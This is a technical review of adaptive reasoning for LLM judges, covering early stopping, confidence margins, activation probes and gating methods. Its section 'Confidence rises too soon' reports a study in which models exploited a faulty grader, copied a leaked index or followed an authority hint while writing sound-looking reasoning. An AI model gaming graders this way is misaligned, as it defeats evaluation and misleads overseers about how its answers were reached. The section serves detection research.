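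An oracle that stopped each chain at its best point raised accuracy by only 1.8 points with this model and 2.5 with a 7-billion-parameter one, while saving 39% of tokens. ThinkBrake's hindsight test found a gain of about 8 points, but it used another model and checked after every sentence, whereas Zhou and colleagues checked every 512 tokens. More frequent checks find more answers that were briefly right. None of the 44 practical settings that Zhou and colleagues tried on the smaller model improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. Stopping when trial answers agreed saved 42% of tokens but lowered accuracy from 77.3% to 65.5%.

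The study also explains why long reasoning can look harmful when it isn't: easier attempts finish first, which lowers the average accuracy of those still running. Suppose three of four attempts have the right answer, and two of those three finish. Accuracy among the remaining attempts falls from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among the smaller model's unfinished attempts fell by 8.3 points. The attempts that kept running improved by 8.5 points, but losing the easier ones lowered the average by 16.8 points. A developer who set a token limit based on this decline would cut off attempts that were still improving.

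The margin can still be useful in a stopping rule if the developer compares the accuracy of trial and final verdicts in each margin band, as with escalation. If trial verdicts above some margin are right 92% of the time and final verdicts on the same cases are right 93% of the time, stopping early lowers accuracy on those cases by one point, which the saved tokens may justify.

### How early answers settle

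In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prompted the model for a trial answer after every sentence of reasoning. With Qwen3-4B, the answer changed in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. The table gives the results by task, excluding changes that the model quickly reversed.

| Task | Answer never changed | Tokens after the last change |
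|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 67% | 867 |
| Mathematics with numeric answers | 24% | 1,193 |
| Writing a search query | 63% | 107 |
| Choosing a tool | 99% | 856 |

The overall figure of 32% depends heavily on the mix of tasks, since the answer changed on about three quarters of the mathematics problems and almost never on tool choices. Judging between two labels is probably most like the multiple-choice tasks, unless the judge has to work out a solution first. The token averages seem to cover only queries whose answer changed at least once, because otherwise nearly all the reasoning about tools would come after the last change. If so, the average for tool choices comes from about a dozen queries.

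A settled answer is not necessarily right, and only hindsight shows which change was the last. Before smoothing, the answer to a multiple-choice question changed 3.6 times on average, and the model soon reversed more than half of those changes. A rule that checks a single trial answer may stop the reasoning during one of these brief changes. Requiring the same answer over several sentences is safer, though it saves fewer tokens. Datta and colleagues used a classifier that read the network's activations and saved about 500 tokens per query, with a loss of less than 2% in accuracy. That saving is much smaller than the one calculated with hindsight, but probably closer to what a developer can expect.

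### Confidence that rises too soon

Early confidence can mean that a case is easy, but it can also mean that the model has taken a shortcut. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, created shortcuts in three ways:

- The prompt claimed that a Stanford professor thought a certain answer was right, and gave the correct one.
- During training, the question's index number was always the correct answer, and the model learned to copy it.
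- During training, the grader also accepted any number divisible by 5, and the model learned to produce such numbers.

An answer counted as a shortcut if it passed with the hint or the faulty grader but failed without it. The written reasoning for shortcut answers often looked sound. Zhang and colleagues asked the model for an answer after each reasoning step, measured the entropy of its distribution at that point, and combined the results over the whole response. Shortcut answers tended to have low entropy, and so high confidence, from the start, while confidence in properly derived answers rose gradually.

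On mathematics problems with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, this score separated shortcuts from properly derived answers with an AUROC of 0.78 for the professor's hint, 0.87 for the index number and about 0.9 for the faulty grader. The AUROCs were lower on questions about code, at 0.64 to 0.77. Results depended heavily on the confidence measure. The probability of the correct answer had an AUROC of 0.95 for the index number but only 0.10 for the faulty grader, because that shortcut led to wrong answers.

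An early-stopping rule would accept shortcut answers sooner than other answers. It could also stop a judge sooner if one of the candidate answers claimed that experts had confirmed it. Letting the judge reason for longer may not help, since the models in these experiments went on to justify the answer they had started with.

High early confidence alone is a poor sign that a hint is driving the verdict, though. Zhang and colleagues kept only difficult mathematics problems, on which a model has little legitimate reason to be sure immediately. In an ordinary workload, most of the verdicts flagged for high early confidence would probably come from easy cases. Early confidence is more informative when there are other reasons to think a case is hard, such as a problem that usually takes a long derivation. For these cases, the developer can remove the suspected hint, such as a claim of expert approval,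 and run the judge again. If the verdict changes, it probably depended on the hint.

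## Signals that can replace or supplement the margin

The margin uses only a small part of what a language model computes before its verdict. The input to the network's last step is an *activation vector*, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers for the current position in the text, and the margin reduces that list to one number. A developer with access to the activations can look in them for signs of error that the margin doesn't capture.

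### The margin as a projection

Every token in the vocabulary has an output vector of the same length as the activation vector. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. Some models also add a constant for each token, the bias. If $h$ is the activation vector, $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the output vectors of "A" and "B", and $b_A$ and $b_B$ are their biases, the signed margin is

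$$m = z_A - z_B = (w_A - w_B)\cdot h + (b_A - b_B)$$

Apart from the constant, the margin is a projection of $h$ onto one direction, $w_A - w_B$, so moving $h$ at right angles to that direction leaves the margin unchanged. In a toy model with three-entry vectors, $w_A = (1,0,0)$, $w_B = (0,1,0)$ and no biases, the activation vectors $(3,1,4)$ and $(3,1,-4)$ both give a margin of 2. If the third entry recorded which answer was longer, the margin would not include that information. Real activation vectors are much longer, with 5,120 entries in Mistral-Small-24B. Adding up several spellings of each label brings in only a few more directions.

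A *linear probe* reads the same vector along a direction learned from labelled cases. It computes

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(v\cdot h + a)}}$$

and training chooses $v$ and $a$ so that $s$ is high for one label and low for the other. The two-label probability of "A" has exactly this form, with $v$ fixed at $w_A - w_B$. A developer can train a probe to predict which answer is better, which gives a rival verdict, or whether the judge's verdict is right, which gives a rival confidence. Either way, the developer needs the model's weights and labelled cases. The probe may also learn a shortcut, such as length, that happens to match the labels.

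### Neurons that change confidence but not the verdict

Most language models normalize the activation vector before the output step. LayerNorm, the common version, subtracts the average of the entries and divides by their standard deviation, so a large value in one direction shrinks the vector in all the others. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that some neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 and four other model families affect the output through this division.

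These *entropy neurons* write to directions that have almost no direct effect on any logit. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions out of 768. A large value in these directions raises the standard deviation, and the division then shrinks all the logit differences by about the same factor. If the standard deviation rises by half, a margin of 3 becomes 2 and the confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.88, but the verdict stays the same. The effect is like temperature scaling, except that the temperature differs from case to case, so it can change how cases rank by confidence.

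To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average value, first letting the divisor change and then holding it fixed. Fixing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it removed a substantial part of the effect for the six entropy neurons, and most of it in some cases. Neurons that lowered confidence improved the model's predictions where it was wrong and worsened them where it was right, as hedging would. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, and the tests used ordinary text instead of verdicts.

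A standard way to explain an output is to multiply each component's contribution by the output vectors and see which logits it raises. This method misses entropy neurons and much of what drives an LLM judge's verdict. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) ranked the components of 41 judges by this direct contribution and again by how much removing each one changed the verdict. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.31, because 82% of the effect travelled through later parts of the network. To find the source of a bias, a developer therefore has to remove components and measure how the verdict changes.

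### Reading a preference from the activations

Mukherjee and Sitaram also tested whether a judge's activations contain a better verdict than the one it prints. Using 50 open-weight judges and eight benchmarks of answer pairs, they trained two probes to predict the human preference. The *layer probe* applies the model's own output step at every layer to get an early version of the verdict, and learns one weight per layer. The *activation probe* uses 48 summary values computed from the whole activation vector. Both probes average over the two presentation orders. The table gives accuracy and includes, for comparison, a classifier that uses only the answers' lengths.

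| Benchmark | Length only | Printed verdict | Averaged over orders | Layer probe | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 62.0% | 68.4% | 84.0% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80% | 48.3% | 45.6% | 75.8% | 84.6% |
| RewardBench, easy | 77% | 69.0% | 81.5% | 86.8% | 87.9% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 62.6% | 69.7% | 73.9% | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 56.6% | 61.6% | 62.3% | 63.1% |
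| JudgeBench | 52% | 51.6% | 54.5% | 54.0% | 54.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51% | 56.4% | 60.8% | 62.2% | 64.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 55.1% | 58.2% | 56.3% | 55.5% |

The gap on RewardBench 2 is large, but length alone predicts the benchmark's labels better than either probe does. With nine surface features removed, including length and formatting, a probe beat a control with shuffled labels by only 8.6 points, so most of the gap probably comes from a pattern in the benchmark.

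The evidence from LLMBar is stronger. In its adversarial pairs, the worse answer looks better, and the judges chose it more often than not. With the surface features removed, the activation probe still scored 68.6%, against 50.7% for the shuffled control. The judges' activations contained some information about quality that their verdicts did not reflect.

On JudgeBench, the activation probe was only 0.3 points better than averaging the two orders. Mukherjee and Sitaram attribute this to the lack of a misleading length cue. Another likely reason is that JudgeBench often requires a derivation, and a probe cannot read a result the model has not computed. In the comparison of JEV and GPT-6, reasoning helped most on cases that require a derivation. Reasoning may therefore suit errors that occur because the judge has not finished working out the answer, while a probe may be better for those where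 style outweighs what it has already worked out.

To use the probe in a gate, the researchers measured its confidence as the distance of its output from 0.5. Their score appears to be the accuracy among accepted cases, averaged over every share of cases a gate could accept. The probe scored 0.822 on LLMBar, compared with 0.431 for the verdict margin, and 0.921 on RewardBench 2, compared with 0.744. On JudgeBench the probe scored slightly lower than the margin, at 0.555 compared with 0.567.

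Much of the probe's advantage comes from its better verdicts, not from a better ranking of cases. If the margins belong to the order-averaged verdicts, then on RewardBench 2, accepting the most confident cases first adds about 8 points to the probe's accuracy and 6 to the verdict's. On LLMBar, however, accepting cases by margin lowers accuracy by 2.5 points, because the judges are more confident when they have chosen the answer with the misleading style.

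Mukherjee and Sitaram tested where a verdict forms by running a judge on one input and replacing its activations at a single layer with those from a contrasting input. The replacement first flipped the verdict at a median of 58% of the way through the network, while reading the final verdict with the model's own output step worked only from about 91% (roughly layers 23 and 36 in a 40-layer model). These positions are approximate because the experiment tried only ten depths on a small sample of pairs. The experiment also does not establish that a judge uses the information a probe finds. How early a judge's verdict formed did not predict how much the judge gained from the probe.

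The layer probe takes little compute. For Mistral-Small-24B, it has 41 learned parameters and needs two passes per pair, the same number as order averaging. With 256 labelled pairs per benchmark, it averaged 68.2% over six judges and four benchmarks, against 60.0% for order averaging. But it has to be fitted to the workload, since a probe trained on LLMBar lost 29 points when applied to RewardBench 2.

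They suggest fitting a probe only if length alone predicts more than about 75% of the labels, a threshold drawn from these eight benchmarks. On Chatbot Arena, which is closer to ordinary use, the activation probe scored only 1.5 points higher than order averaging, which needs no labels or access to the weights.

### Predicting errors from attention heads

*Auditing the Judge* trained a probe to predict whether an answer is right, which is the prediction a gate requires. Its three models solved mathematics problems and graded their own solutions. The probe reads the outputs of attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current position. It keeps the 32 heads that best separate right solutions from wrong ones in the training data and passes their outputs to a small neural network, which makes the probe nonlinear.

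The table compares the probe with the probability of "yes" at the same position. The last three columns give the share of all wrong answers that fall in the lowest-scoring 5%, and the largest share possible for any signal at that cutoff.

| Model and data | AUROC, "yes" probability | AUROC, probe | Caught by "yes" probability | Caught by probe | Most possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 0.848 | 0.879 | 26.3% | 48.7% | 82.5% |
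| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 0.873 | 0.858 | 30.8% | 40.2% | 61.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.697 | 0.813 | 12.0% | 22.7% | 27.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 0.822 | 0.914 | 20.0% | 25.4% | 27.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 0.848 | 0.888 | 15.7% | 17.0% | 18.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 0.696 | 0.865 | 8.0% | 10.1% | 10.1% |

The probe caught more errors than the "yes" probability in all six cases. On MATH it came close to the limit, which means that nearly every answer it flagged was wrong. With Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, it caught more errors at 5% despite a slightly lower AUROC. This can happen because the AUROC weighs all budgets equally. If $\pi$ is the share of answers that are wrong, the share of errors caught, averaged over every budget from 0% to 100%, is

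$$\frac{\pi}{2} + (1-\pi)\,\text{AUROC}$$

On GSM8K, the probe's lead had disappeared for Gemma and Qwen by an escalation budget of 20%, so a developer who plans to escalate 5% of cases should compare signals at 5%.

The study also used both signals to choose which GSM8K problems should get five new solutions and a majority vote. With 10% of problems selected, the probe beat random selection by 2.2 points for Llama and 0.9 for Gemma. It beat the "yes" probability by 1.2 points for Llama but gained nothing for Gemma, whose "yes" probability was already a good guide. A classifier that used no activations, only simple properties of the solution such as its length and number of digits, beat random selection by 1.2 points for Llama and 0.6 for Gemma, more than half of the probe's gain.

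Each probe needed about 7,000 labelled answers from the same model and kind of task. When the researchers trained a probe on one set of problems and tested it on the other, its AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.27, and the "yes" probability did better than the probe in five of six comparisons. The number of bits per weight and the limit on reply length changed along with the problems, so the cause of the drop is unclear. A developer would have to validate the probe again after any such change. A probe is most attractive when the judge's own confidence is a weak signal, the escalation budget is small, and the developer already has many labelled cases from a stable workload.

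### Predicting a repair instead of an error

Neither study trained a probe to predict whether more computation would fix a wrong verdict. Like the margin, a correctness probe estimates only whether the current answer is right, as *Auditing the Judge* acknowledges.

The Llama results show how much that limitation can reduce the gain from voting. The model's first answers were wrong on 229 of 1,308 problems. Voting corrected 120 of these but changed 28 right answers to wrong ones. An oracle that selected only the 120 correctable problems for voting would gain 9.2 points. A perfect correctness probe would identify all 229 errors, but not which 120 voting could correct. If it selected 120 of them at random, about 63 would be correctable, for a gain of 4.8 points, which is just over half of the oracle's gain with the same number of selections.

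Developers could train the same kind of probe to predict repairs directly, much as Jitkrittum and colleagues trained their gate on an image classifier's output probabilities. Most training cases would be of little use, though, since 1,160 of the 1,308 outcomes stayed the same in the Llama experiment. It is not yet known whether activations contain enough information to predict repairs.

### Agreement among samples

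Without access to the weights, a developer can still ask the model to assess its own answer, as P(True) and stated confidence do, or run it several times and see whether the verdicts agree. When the probabilities are available, agreement between direct verdicts adds no information. If a judge gives A a probability of 0.80, about eight of ten sampled verdicts will be A, and the resulting estimate will typically be off by 0.13. Sampling therefore gives a noisier estimate of the same probability and takes ten runs instead of one. In Mukherjee and Sitaram's tests, a majority vote over five sampled verdicts raised accuracy only from 56.8% to 58.1%.

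Agreement among reasoned verdicts is more informative, but measuring it requires at least two of them, so it cannot be used to decide whether to reason at all. It is better suited to deciding when to stop sampling. *Dynamic voting*, for example, samples one chain of reasoning at a time and stops once enough of them agree.

Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Sample*, try to make that decision from a single finished chain. After each sentence, their system records the probabilities of the possible answers, the entropy of the generated tokens and properties of the text, such as hedging words and overlap with the question. A small neural network uses the whole sequence to estimate how likely the final answer is to be right. If the estimate is below a threshold, the system starts dynamic voting. Like the VERDI score, it looks for signs of error in the written reasoning instead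 of the verdict token.

Across four sets of multiple-choice questions, the system used 72% fewer tokens than voting over ten chains, with accuracy 0.4 points lower, and 37% fewer than dynamic voting, with accuracy 0.3 points lower. All the baselines sampled several chains, so the comparison does not show how much better than chance the network's choices were. Xiong and colleagues trained the network only on medical exam questions and used 500 labelled questions from each set to choose a threshold. With GPT-OSS 20B, the thresholds ranged from 0.20 on mathematics to 0.80 on general knowledge, so the estimates were not comparable across tasks.

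The properties of the text did nearly as well as the probabilities. The system averaged 911 tokens per question with the text alone, 884 with the numerical signals alone and 805 with both, at almost the same accuracy. A developer whose interface hides log-probabilities could keep much of the saving. The method is worth considering for a judge that must reason on every case and only has to decide whether to take a vote. For deciding whether to reason at all, the margin on a direct verdict takes less compute.

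### Predicting the gain from the first tokens

Liu, Xu and Li (2025), in *Token Signature*, try to directly predict how much reasoning will help. They give the model only the question, record the probability of each of the first 50 tokens of its reply, and compute the rank correlation between a token's position and its probability. A positive correlation means that later tokens tend to be more probable. The correlation tended to be positive on benchmarks where step-by-step reasoning helped.

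The experiment covered four models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters and 14 question sets. Averaging the probabilities over a whole set before computing the correlation gave a sign that correctly predicted whether reasoning would bring a significant gain in 50 of the 56 combinations of model and set (89%). Computing a correlation for each question and then averaging gave correct predictions in 39 combinations (70%).

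A much simpler rule does nearly as well on Llama-3.2-3B, the one model with detailed results. Predicting a gain from reasoning on every mathematics and formal logic set, and on no others, would be right on 12 of 14 sets, compared with 13 for the averaged probabilities. But the signature can also distinguish between models. On one set of logic problems, reasoning helped two models and hurt the other two, and the signature's sign matched the direction of the effect for all four.

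Liu and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that uses each question's correlation to choose between a direct and a reasoned answer. It used 39% fewer tokens than reasoning on every question, with accuracy close to that of the better mode on each set. But they fitted it separately on 50 labelled questions from each set, so it could have achieved much of this by learning to reason on every question in one set and none in another.

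The method also needs a reply of about 50 tokens, which may already contain reasoning, so it does not work on a judge that outputs one letter. It may help a developer with many unlabelled tasks make a first guess at which ones would benefit from reasoning. Once the developer has a few hundred labelled cases, they can measure the gain directly by running those cases with and without reasoning.

### Unfamiliar cases and close calls

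A margin can be small because two answers are nearly equal, and it can be large even when the answers are unlike anything in the judge's training data. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) measures closeness and unfamiliarity separately. Its reward model takes both answers together as input and returns a preference strength $g$ and an uncertainty $u$, which grows with the pair's distance from the training data. The prediction is $g/u$, and pairs with $u$ above a threshold go to a reasoning judge, DeepSeek-R1.

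Such a gate can make the opposite choice from a margin gate. It accepts a familiar pair with nearly equal answers, where a second opinion might be little better than another guess, and escalates an unfamiliar pair even if the reward model strongly prefers one answer. Xu and colleagues compute $u$ in a single pass by limiting how much the network's layers can distort distances between inputs and replacing the usual output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty increases for inputs farther from its training data.

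The reward model alone was right on 87.3% of RewardBench pairs and 68.0% of RM-Bench pairs. Sending every pair to DeepSeek-R1 raised these to 92.3% and 88.1%. When only some pairs were sent, selecting them by uncertainty was more accurate than selecting them at random, both for the same number of calls and for the same reasoning time. The correlation between uncertainty and accuracy was weak, at −0.21 and −0.23. The comparison was with random selection, so it remains unclear whether $u$ selects pairs better than the reward model's own margin would.

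This approach requires training a reward model with the special output layer on a large set of preference pairs, then using further labels to set a threshold for a target accuracy. It makes most sense for teams that already train reward models and expect unfamiliar inputs, as in reinforcement learning, where the model being trained keeps producing new kinds of answers.

### Models trained to choose whether to think

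Training can also build the gate into the model. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, start from reasoning models that always think before they write a solution. In their method, the model can skip the thinking by generating the end-of-thinking marker as its first token. Reinforcement learning rewards each response with

$$R - \bar R_{\text{ref}} + \delta \cdot [\text{no thinking}]$$

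where $R$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\bar R_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's average on the same problem, and the bracket is 1 if the model skipped the thinking. With $\delta = 0.05$, skipping pays on a problem when it lowers the chance of a right answer by less than five points. This is the cost rule for escalation, $c_1 - c_0 > k$, with $\delta$ in the place of $k$. At first the model would never skip the thinking, so the researchers forced it to in half of the training samples.

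The 7-billion-parameter model skipped thinking on 99.6% of problems in GSM8K, 76.6% in MATH-500 and 6.3% in the harder AIME 2024. Its responses were 40% shorter on average, and its accuracy rose by 2.3 points. Part of that rise must come from the training itself, because a smaller model gained 5.5 points even with $\delta = 0$, when skipping earned no bonus. The responses without thinking still contained a written solution, averaging 309 tokens on GSM8K, so they were not direct verdicts.

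Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *AdaThinking-E*, trained a model to make a similar choice on questions about documents and charts. It begins each reply with a special token that selects either thinking or answering directly. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model soon stopped choosing to think. Their method therefore rewards high entropy at that token early in training, so that the model keeps trying both modes, and low entropy later, so that it settles on one for each question. The method also gives more weight to the mode that has been right more often on the question.

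Wang and colleagues could insert either token by hand, so they measured both modes with the same weights. The last column below compares the trained choice with thinking on the same share of questions, chosen at random.

| Test | Never thinking | Always thinking | Model chooses | Share with thinking | Gain over random (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 88.4 | 88.5 | 89.1 | 24% | 0.7 |
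| CharXiv, descriptive | 82.6 | 83.3 | 83.5 | 11% | 0.8 |
| CharXiv, reasoning | 55.2 | 56.2 | 56.7 | 27% | 1.2 |
| OCR-Reasoning | 21.7 | 26.1 | 26.5 | 62% | 2.1 |

The trained choice beat random selection on all four tests, but thinking added little on the first three. On OCR-Reasoning, where thinking added 4.4 points, the model still chose to think on 62% of the questions, similar to the share for the margin gates on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-27B.

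Both methods require control over the model's weights and thousands of questions with checkable answers. Zhang and colleagues used 40,000 mathematics problems and about 900 GPU-hours for their larger model. Training also fixes the trade-off between accuracy and cost, so the developer has to retrain the model to change $\delta$. AdaThinking-E is designed to push the probability of its mode token towards 0 or 1, which leaves little room for adjusting a threshold on it. A margin gate needs no training, and its operator can change the threshold whenever prices or the consequences of errors change. A trained mode is therefore a better fit for a high-volume workload with a stable trade-off, especially if the developer planned to train the model anyway.
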